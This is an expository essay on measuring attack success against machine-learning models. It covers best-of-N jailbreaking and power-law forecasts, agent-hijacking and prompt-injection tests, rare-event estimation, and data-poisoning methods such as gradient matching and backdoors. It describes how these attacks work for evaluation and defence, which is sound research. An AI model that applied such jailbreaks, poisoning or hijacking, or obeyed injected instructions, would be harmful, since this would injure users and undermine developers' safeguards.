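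*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) describes a general theory of such calculations. The attacker in this theory, like Shannon's enemy, knows the system and the probabilities but not the secret. He makes the guess with the highest expected gain, both before and after seeing an output. The theory measures both his average gain over all outputs and his gain after the most useful output. For the spammer with the 80 per cent clue, these are 0.63 and 0.74.

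An extra observation never reduces the attacker's success on average, but a particular observation can lower the success he expects. If the financial words reached the bank only 30 per cent of the time, a spammer who learned that his message was going there would lower his expected success rate from 0.50 to 0.30. If he knew the recipient of every message, his average would still rise to 0.60.

It also matters when the attacker learns the secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, use an example with a hidden bit x, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The defender picks one of two programs to process it. The attacker supplies an input, also 0 or 1, and tries to guess x from the output. Program 0 multiplies x by his input. Program 1 returns the opposite of x if his input is 0. If his input is 1,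 it returns x a third of the time and the opposite of x otherwise. The attacker's chances of guessing x, if he knows which program produced the output, are:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to pick the program. An attacker who sees the result before he chooses his input can pick the one that reveals x, so he is always right. If he sees the result only after choosing his input, he does best with input 1 and is right 5/6 of the time. If he never sees it, he cannot interpret the output as well, and he does best with input 0, which makes him right 3/4 of the time. Hiding the result until the attacker has chosen his input therefore protects x a little, and never revealing it protects x more.

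Nobody can write out such a table for a real classifier with random noise. Carlini and colleagues advise the tester to repeat each step of the attack with several draws of the noise and look for a change that works on average. This is a search for the best a against an unknown k. They warn defenders not to rely on the number of possible draws. An input that fools the model under a moderate number of draws will often fool it under new ones too, just as the single word gets past every filter.

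### Who chooses each parameter

A parameter that a tester draws at random might, in a real attack, be set by the attacker, by the defender or by nobody. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) explain why this difference matters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. Ordinary tests assume that the data a classifier meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. An attacker breaks this assumption, but only for the things he can change. Biggio and colleagues therefore work out the attacker's best strategy from his goal, knowledge and capability. They then build test data in which the parts he attacks follow that strategy and everything else keeps its original distribution.

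A tester who follows this approach maximises over whatever the attacker controls and samples the rest from the conditions of real use. The same parameter can belong to either group, depending on the attack. In a poisoning experiment, for example, the tester may pick at random the image that the model should get wrong. A smuggler who wants to get any weapon past an image scanner can choose the weapon that is easiest to disguise, so an average over weapons underestimates the threat he poses. A fugitive who wants a camera to misread his own face cannot choose a different face. The random bits used in the defender's training are usually outside the attacker's control, so averaging over them is right, but an attacker who generates his poison with a random procedure can run it many times and keep the best result.

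The choice of victim can matter just as much. A spammer who only wants to sell something can write to the hospital alone, and his success rate is then the maximum, 0.90. One who needs a foothold in the bank has to use the financial words, which lowers his success rate to 0.60, so an average over the two organisations describes neither spammer.

An attack's average success over random settings is a lower bound on its optimal success if the tester randomises only things that the attacker controls and draws only values that the attacker could use. The attacker could do equally well on average by drawing his settings as the tester did, and may do better by choosing them. If the tester pads messages with words that no advertisement could contain, a real spammer may be unable to match his average. Finding the best settings may also take more trials than the attacker can run, in which case his actual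 success lies between the average and the optimum.

The bound holds only if the test draws situations as often as they occur in reality. Suppose half of all recipients use a third kind of filter, which always stops both lists, and the tester has left it out. He measures an average success of 0.45. In reality, even a spammer who knows every recipient's filter gets through only 37.5 per cent of the time, because his 75 per cent success rate applies to only half of the mail. The tester's random average is therefore higher than the best result any spammer could achieve without choosing his victims. If the tester had instead included too many of these resistant filters, his figure would have been too low.

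Chouldechova and colleagues found an error of this kind in a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. The test used 160 requests that were meant to violate the providers' rules, but many were harmless, such as a question about how people who make adult content manage their online presence. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of the requests, and with more than 80 per cent in some categories. Of the ten requests in the category of political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. An average over these requests is a poor measure of success with requests that a provider wants its model to refuse, and is probably too high.

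The tester must also recognise success. In jailbreak tests, the judge is often another program. If it detects a share T of the real successes and wrongly counts a share F of the failures as successes, a true success rate α will be measured, on average, as Tα + F(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate, 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. On one model, the judge detects 90 per cent of the successes but also counts 30 per cent of the failures, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. On the other, it detects 76 per cent of the successes and counts 16 per cent of the failures, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. A lenient judge can make the measured average over random settings higher than the true success rate of the best setting.

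An attacker can have good reason to choose settings at random when the defender can anticipate his choice. In the example with the two programs, suppose the attacker always learns which program ran before he guesses. If the defender knows that the input will be 1, he runs program 1, and the attacker is right only 2/3 of the time. If the attacker instead chooses input 0 with probability 2/5 and input 1 with probability 3/5, he is right 4/5 of the time whichever program the defender picks. With equal probabilities, he can be sure of being right only 3/4 of the time, so a test that drew the two inputs equally often could still underestimate his success rate. Once the defender has committed to a program, or to fixed odds for the two, some single input does at least as well as any mixture.

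### Where the average is the better measure

Average success can still be a good measure for other purposes, such as comparing two attack methods. A fair comparison gives both methods the same targets and the same number of tries, and averaging over single tries is a simple way to do this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison that gave the methods unequal numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak, which varies how a model samples its words, succeeded with 89 per cent of requests, against 31 per cent for a rival that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But they had generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while generating only one answer with the rival. Even a method with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding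 at least once in 392 independent answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the same 49 sampling configurations on Llama 2, an openly available language model from Meta, generating 49 answers per request with each. The average success rate of a single answer stayed around 20 per cent, except at the most random configurations, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the sampling became more random. That share can rise while the average stays the same because it also depends on how successes are spread over the requests. For example, the average is 20 per cent whether two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do, or all ten have a 20 per cent chance on each answer. In the first case, two of the ten requests have a success in 49 answers, while in the second nearly all do.

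The average showed that most of the jailbreak's advantage came from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated Chu and colleagues' plain requests 50 times with very random sampling, and got at least one successful answer for 83 per cent of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88 per cent on that model with about as many tries, although the judges were not identical. If users can ask as often as they like, the provider should still worry about the higher success rate that comes with repeated tries. But to get credit for a new method, a researcher has to show that it works better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

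Choosing targets at random beforehand and reporting every result also keeps researchers from showing only their best cases. A demonstration of one spectacular success shows the best result of everything the researchers tried, and readers seldom learn how much that was. It can prove that a weakness exists, which Chouldechova and colleagues accept as a purpose in its own right, but not that the weakness is common.

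Many of a classifier's errors have causes that nobody chose, such as a dirty camera or traffic noise picked up by a microphone. Averaging over such disturbances gives the expected error rate. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure the probability that a classifier gives the same answer after random noise has altered its input. They imagine one picture for which the classifier labels 99 per cent of the slightly altered versions correctly, and another for which it labels only 1 per cent correctly. Both count as vulnerable in a worst-case test, because the classifier gets at least one altered version of each wrong, but their averages differ. Han and colleagues used this average to find vulnerable pictures in datasets and to show that common models are much less robust for some classes of object than for others.

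Han and colleagues recommend the average for understanding and debugging models and the worst case for security. They also suggest that a picture is easier to attack when the model misclassifies more of the versions around it. This is true for an attacker who tries changes at random, who would need about 100 tries for the first picture and usually only one for the second. It is less clear for an attacker who can follow the model's gradients straight to the 1 per cent of changes that work, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty also depends on the search method.

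Robey and colleagues object to the worst case on different grounds. Training a classifier against the worst possible change to each picture makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, and they argue that a few rare changes cause most of this loss. They propose counting a picture as a failure only if more than a share ρ of the possible changes produce a wrong label. When they tested classifiers for robustness to 99 per cent of changes on a standard collection of small photographs, their training method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points. Ignoring the last 1 per cent makes sense for natural noise, but an attacker who knows the model will look for those changes, and robustness to the other 99 per cent doesn't help if he can find them.

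A designer who expects both accidents and attacks has to weigh one against the other. Carlini and colleagues concede that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of ordinary accuracy. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a new filter cuts the attacker's best success rate from 90 to 10 per cent but raises the share of ordinary messages misjudged from 1 to 2 per cent. Out of a million messages, the filter stops 80 more attacks and misjudges about 10,000 more ordinary messages. It is worth having only if a successful attack does more than about 125 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. But the attacker chooses how many attacks to send, and without the filter he may well send more once he finds that 90 per cent get through.

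## How many trials it takes to find a strong attack

A tester who draws settings at random can keep the best one instead of averaging over them all. With enough draws, the best one may come close to the setting an informed attacker would choose. The number of draws needed depends on how rare good settings are and how much they differ from one another.

### Keeping the best of many draws

Suppose the tester wants at least one setting from the best fraction q of all those he could draw. A single draw misses that fraction with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. His chance of finding one is therefore

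1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Fifty-nine random draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the top 5 per cent of settings. Reaching the same chance takes 299 draws for the top 1 per cent and 2,995 for the top 0.1 per cent, or roughly 3/q draws for the top fraction q. The total number of settings makes no difference, whether it is a thousand or a billion.

The formula gives the chance of finding a highly ranked setting, but that setting may still have a low success rate. Suppose an attack has one adjustable number, and its success rate rises smoothly to 60 per cent at the best value and falls off smoothly on either side. The top 5 per cent of values all lie close to the peak, so 59 draws will probably find one that is almost as good as the best. But suppose instead that the attack chooses from a million lists of padding words, one of which gets every spam message through, while the others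 get at most 12 per cent through. 59 draws will still probably find a list in the top 5 per cent, but the chance of drawing the perfect list is only 59 in a million, so the best list found will almost certainly be a weak one.

Random draws also do badly when a strong attack has many parts that all have to be right. Suppose a spammer makes 20 yes-or-no choices about his wording, and each right choice lowers the filter's spam score a little. There are about a million combinations. The best of 59 random ones will most likely have 15 choices right, and the best of 1,000 will most likely have 17. A spammer who can see the score can get all 20 right in 21 tries by changing one choice at a time and keeping the changes that lower it. Random draws are less efficient because they don't use the results of earlier tries.

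### When every trial comes up clean

Carlini and colleagues argue for searching for failures over sampling at random, using the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. They point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a failure, so the tester can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A 95 per cent chance would require about three billion tests. They would rather have a powerful adversary try to cause the failure, and they regard it as strong evidence of reliability if the adversary cannot. The strength of that evidence depends on the adversary's skill, since a search can also miss a failure.

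A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in a million trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million, but that limit is still 3,000 times the rate in the example.

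This limit applies to settings chosen at random, not to an attacker who searches for a strong one. If 1,000 random codes all fail to open a combination lock, a random code probably works less than 0.3 per cent of the time, but a thief who has found the right code can still open the lock.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where the model was operating a web browser. If these scenarios were a random sample of what such a model encounters in use, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 2.3 per cent. Even this good result would allow attacks to succeed on up to about one page in fifty, and an attacker would look for those pages.

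The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. According to VentureBeat, an attack on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, they would put the success rate there below 1.5 per cent. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the same attack succeeded on the first attempt 17.8 per cent of the time.

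Even very rare failures matter to a company whose model answers billions of queries a day, but the company cannot find them by sampling at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using importance sampling, which here means building an unsafe version of the model that fails more often and sampling answers from it. To correct for the higher failure rate, each answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

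Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the true probability. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the answer. In practice, the method has estimated probabilities of this size from 500 samples.

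The estimate can be wrong when the unsafe model seldom gives some of the harmful answers that the original can give. Most samples then miss those answers, so the estimate is too low, but when one appears, its enormous weight can make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators for rare events can collapse to zero or be systematically biased. Even with a perfect estimate of how often a model gives a harmful answer to one query, the company would not know which other query an attacker might find.

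### Repeating the same attack

Because a language model's answers vary, an attacker can also succeed by repeating the same attack. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much repetition helps in agent hijacking. This is a form of indirect prompt injection against an agent, a language model that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as email. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across text containing the attacker's instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

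CAISI looked at five things the attacker might want the agent to do:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- download and run a malicious program
- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent email, and send the user a ransom demand

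The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on a single attempt, averaged over the five tasks. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent.

That rise is smaller than it would have been if every task had a 57 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of 25 failures in a row would then be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100 per cent. The tasks must therefore have had different success rates. Suppose, for illustration, that there were five tasks with success rates on one attempt of 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.10 and 0, which average 0.57. After 25 attempts, the first three are practically certain to have succeeded at least once, the fourth has done so with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93, and the fifth never succeeds, so the mean is about 0.79. About three quarters of the increase comes from the fourth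 task.

Success rates of 0.7125 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth would also give averages of 57 per cent at first and 80 per cent after 25 attempts, so these two averages do not identify which tasks are at risk. CAISI therefore broke the results down by task and found some rates well above the average and others well below it. Attacks using the malicious program often succeeded, and they are also among the most dangerous because they can enable many other attacks. Stealing the files seldom worked, but CAISI argues that it still matters because of the harm it would do. An average that gives file theft the same weight as a harmless email is hard to interpret as a measure of risk.

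Later tests show the same shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows what the rate would have been if attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success in every case.

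| Test | First attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Rate if all cases were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

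The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. But in every row, extrapolating from the first attempt as if all cases were alike would have overstated the risk, slightly after 10 attempts and by a lot after 100.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running thousands of attempts on every request is expensive, so researchers have looked for a way to predict the result from fewer. Much of this work concerns best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes small random changes to a forbidden request, such as altering letters or capitals, and tries up to N versions until one works. For many models, the average success rate over a set of requests follows a regular pattern. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is, for large N, approximately

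C · N⁻ᵇ

where C and b are constants that depend on the model, the attack and the requests. This is a power law. With b = 0.5, for instance, a hundred times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to a tenth.

The pattern looks odd at first, because the chance that a single request survives N independent attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed on 159 harmful requests that each one does follow the faster curve. The power law appears only in the average, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share still unbroken is then

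∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1)

which is 10 per cent after 9 attempts and 1 per cent after 99. The easy requests break almost at once, and from then on the average depends on how many very hard ones remain.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law holds when the density of requests with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. When b is small, many requests are very hard and the attacker progresses slowly. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the law. The attack succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average, and the success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

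*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve changes to a faster, exponential one after enough attempts, and *Escaping Alignment* attributes this change to the limited size of the test sets. This is plausible because any finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average follows that request's own exponential curve. A provider whose users can think of endless new requests would not see the change so soon.

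Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the power law into a forecast. Let S(n) be the share of requests broken within n attempts each. The predicted share after a larger number N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)ᵇ

If attacks succeed on 60 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and b is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·³, or about 80 per cent. The exponent b is estimated by counting the successes for each request and fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the underlying success rates.

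Feng and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The simpler method goes wrong with hard requests. For example, a request with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has about a 61 per cent chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The simpler method then treats it as unbreakable, although 1,000 attempts would break it more than 99 per cent of the time. They tested both methods on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. When predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 100, the simpler method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and theirs by 1.66. In its worst case, their forecast was about six points too low.

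The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write suffixes for jailbreak prompts, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests and the trained model on 75 per cent, according to one of the judges. Some rankings are less sensitive to the number of attempts. In Schneier on Security's figures, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, lower than the 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol after one.

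Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that extending a straight line through success rates for small numbers of attempts, plotted on logarithmic axes, often predicts the rates for larger numbers poorly. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and some points are much more uncertain than others. The success rates may also not yet follow a power law. In their tests, the line sometimes predicted success rates above 100 per cent. They too fit a Beta distribution instead, and use most of their attempts on the hardest requests, because these determine the success rate at large numbers of attempts.

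All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that a request's success rate stays the same. Kazdan and colleagues say that this leaves out attackers who adapt their prompts to earlier answers. The fitted Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so with enough attempts the predicted average always approaches 100 per cent. If one task in five truly never works, as in the invented example for CAISI's result, the average can never exceed 80 per cent. After a hundred failures, a tester cannot tell such a task from one that works once in 10,000 times, though the second would almost certainly succeed within a million attempts. Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 attempts per problem, and acknowledge that the largest developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more.

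### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Attempts can also consist of many different queries rather than many tries at a fixed set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries will be from a test of only 1,000. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then look at how the score of the top 1/n of queries grows with n. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, this score should rise linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

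Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability p of 0.1 per cent, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 1 per cent. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 3.1 and then 2.0. The forecast is therefore about 4.6 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

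Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts with generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Going from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough to decide whether a risk is negligible, but too imprecise for finer judgements, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean 0.1 or 10 per cent. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because it takes little compute to get this from the model's own calculations. A smaller test sampled answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a specific keyword. In that test, 75 per cent of the forecasts were correct about when the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer would exceed one half.

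The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that users do not adapt to the model. It has been tried only on increases in query volume of up to a thousandfold. Within those limits, it estimates the worst query that ordinary use will produce, which a developer needs to know when a model has many users who are not searching for failures. An attacker who optimises his query may find a far worse one. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

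### When the best result is partly luck

A tester who tries too few settings underestimates the best attack, but one who tries many settings a few times each can overestimate it. Suppose a tester compares 20 settings that each have a true success rate of 30 per cent, and tries each one 10 times. By chance, some will succeed twice and others five or six times. If the tester reports only the best result, it will average about 58 per cent, nearly twice the true rate. More tries reduce this selection bias, but even with 100 per setting, the best result would average about 39 per cent.

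Choosing the best setting separately for each target makes the overestimate worse. With the same numbers, every target would appear to have a setting that works about 58 per cent of the time, and averaging over more targets would not remove the error. Testing each combination of target and setting only a few times can therefore make tailored attacks look more successful than they are, even if the search for settings is poor.

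Luck also makes the 59 draws less reliable, because the formula assumes that the tester recognises a good setting when he draws one. Suppose 3 of his 59 settings succeed half the time and the other 56 succeed 30 per cent of the time. After 10 tries each, one of the three good settings will have the highest score less than half the time, because there are so many ordinary settings that could score high by luck.

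The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of cases and report its success on another. In the example with 20 equal settings, the winner would then average 30 per cent, its true success rate. The tester can also use the first round to pick a few promising settings, compare them with more tries, and save a final set of cases for testing the one he chooses.

Which cases a tester must hold back depends on what he wants to claim. New tries on the same targets remove the effect of luck in the model's answers, but the setting may still suit those particular targets. To claim that the attack works on targets the attacker has never seen, he must run the final test on new targets. CAISI developed new hijacking attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated environment and tested them on the remaining tasks, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new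 attacks also worked in the other three environments. If CAISI chose the strongest attack by its score on the held-out tasks, a little selection bias would remain, but far too little to explain the rise from the strongest older attack's 11 per cent.

An attacker who needs only one success has less reason to care whether it came from luck. About 60 of the tester's 200 tries would succeed, and a thief who wants one authentication code could stop after the first success. The risk to the defender is the chance that at least one of the thief's tries succeeds, which here is close to 100 per cent after a dozen tries. If he has to reuse the winning setting on new victims, he will succeed 30 per cent of the time, so the 58 per cent doesn't describe the risk in either case.

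## Poisoning and privacy attacks tested on randomly drawn targets

In many poisoning experiments, the tester randomly picks a target, the one image that the trained model is meant to misclassify. Each trial takes a lot of computation because the tester has to create poisoned data for that target and then train a new network on it. Published averages are therefore often based on a few dozen targets or fewer.

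### Ten random targets

Later tests have used the method from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) more than any other. In the paper's example, a man wants an airport scanner to classify his bag as safe. He can't add a mislabeled picture of the bag to the training data, but he can slightly alter a small share of the other pictures. Those pictures keep their correct labels, so a human inspector sees nothing wrong.

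Each training step moves a network's weights in a direction set by the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight. A picture of the bag labelled "safe" would push the weights towards the answer the attacker wants. He therefore alters the other pictures until they push the weights in nearly the same direction, by minimising

1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and g₂ is the sum of the gradients from the altered pictures. The value is zero when the two point the same way. The attacker starts from eight random sets of changes, improves each one, and keeps the set with the lowest value.

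Geiping and colleagues tested their poisoning attack on ten cases, each with a random target, a random false label and random pictures to alter. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker alter 1 per cent of the training pictures. They trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset and counted a success only when a network gave the target the false label.

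The victim's networks used data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training pictures. An attacker who ignored this succeeded in 32.5 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 91 per cent for one who included the same flips and shifts in his calculations. Kerckhoffs's principle would grant the attacker this knowledge of how the victim trains.

Geiping and colleagues knew that some targets are easier to poison than others. They drew targets at random because testing every combination was infeasible, and because earlier researchers had used selected pairs of classes, such as birds and dogs, which could give a misleading success rate. Random selection avoids that problem, but ten cases is a small sample. The standard error of the 32.5 per cent success rate was 12 percentage points, which implies that the success rates of the ten cases had a standard deviation of about 39 points.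 If all ten had been equally easy, chance variation over eight networks would have produced a standard deviation of only about 17 points.

### A hundred random trials

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran four older attacks with 100 trials each. For each trial they drew at random one of ten trained networks, a target, a class of pictures to alter, and the pictures themselves. Two of the attacks are backdoors. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single picture by altering training pictures so that the network's internal representations of them are similar to its representation of the target.

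They first reproduced each attack's original conditions as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives success as a percentage of trials. A dash means the test did not apply or the original conditions already included the change.

| Attack | Original conditions | Augmentation and usual optimiser | ResNet-18 as victim | Victim's architecture unknown | Target picture flipped |
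|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 12 | – | 16 | 40 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 18 | 2 | – |

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and ResNet-18 is a widely used network architecture. For convex polytope with augmentation, the figure is 19 per cent in the paper's text but 12 per cent in its table. The targets were random in every column, so the choice of target can't explain these drops. An average over random targets describes one kind of victim, and the figure for another kind may be very different.

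The drops also occurred partly because the attackers did not adjust to the change. The researchers made the victim use augmentation but did not build it into the attacks, and *Witches' Brew* shows experimentally how much building it in can matter. Doing so does not make every method effective, though. When Geiping and colleagues built augmentation into feature collision and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the attack succeeded in about 1 per cent of attempts.

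Schwarzschild and colleagues also proposed a benchmark with fixed rules and the same 100 random cases for every attack. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 45 per cent of cases against networks with the architecture the attacker had used to prepare the poison, but in only 8 per cent against VGG11, an older architecture. Geiping and colleagues then prepared the poison on six networks of three architectures, including VGG11, and success against VGG11 rose to 35 per cent. An attacker who is unsure of the victim's architecture can therefore look for a setting that works on several.

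Both teams recommended random pairs of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that success rates change dramatically with the pair, but their own comparison showed smaller differences. Feature collision succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with the pair from its original paper and 92 per cent with random pairs. For convex polytope the figures were 83 and 88, a difference that could easily be chance. If anything, the original pairs were harder than average, so there is no sign that the attacks' inventors picked easy ones.

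### The spread behind an average of 79 per cent

These experiments are old, but researchers still use gradient matching to study how much targets differ. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some pictures easier to poison than others. They revised the work in September 2026 and retitled it *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

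Their attacker knows the clean training data, the network's architecture, the training procedure and the target. They took the first 100 aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10's test set and attacked each one once with each of the nine false labels, for a total of 900 attacks. They trained eight networks for each attack, with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned.

On average, the 900 attacks succeeded on 78.94 per cent of the networks. But 528 of the attacks (58.67 per cent) succeeded on all eight networks, while 17.44 per cent of the attacks succeeded on fewer than 40 per cent of the networks. The 372 attacks that failed on at least one network succeeded on average on about 49 per cent.

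With a spread like this, ten random cases give only a rough average, and there is about a 15 per cent chance (0.8256¹⁰ ≈ 0.15) that they include none of the hard ones. The owner of a particular bag could not learn much about his own chances even from a precise average.

### Predicting which targets are easy

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict a target's difficulty without attacking it. Their simplest measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of the time that networks classify the picture correctly while they train on clean data. With M networks and N passes through the data, it is

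EPA = (1/MN) × (number of times the answer is correct)

The CIFAR-10 test used 100 networks, each trained for 40 passes, which gave 4,000 predictions per picture. One picture of a car was classified correctly 3,995 times, and poisoning it succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts. A second car was classified correctly 2,710 times and a third only 110 times, and poisoning them succeeded in 90 and 99 per cent of attempts, respectively. The proposed explanation is that a picture whose predicted class keeps changing lies near a boundary between classes, so a few poisoned pictures can push it across.

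They then ran 72,000 attack trials on the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each class. Among aeroplanes, poisoning succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts on high-EPA pictures and 94 per cent on low-EPA ones.

Part of this difference arises because networks often get low-EPA pictures wrong even without poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and false label, a clean network already gave the false label. Xu and colleagues left these out of some later comparisons, but do not say that they did so here. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. In another test, they used only pictures that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. One attack, bullseye polytope, still succeeded on 95 per cent of the low-EPA pictures and 50 per cent of the high-EPA ones.

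In a test with ten easy and ten hard target pictures, the attacker poisoned fifty times as much data to succeed about as often on the hard pictures as on the easy ones. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts on the easy pictures, and poisoning 5 per cent succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts on the hard ones.

EPA is much less useful for pictures between the two extremes. Among 200 random pictures from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so EPA accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.511, or about 26 per cent. The first correlation is too weak for ranking ordinary pictures, though Xu and colleagues cite both as support for EPA because both are negative.

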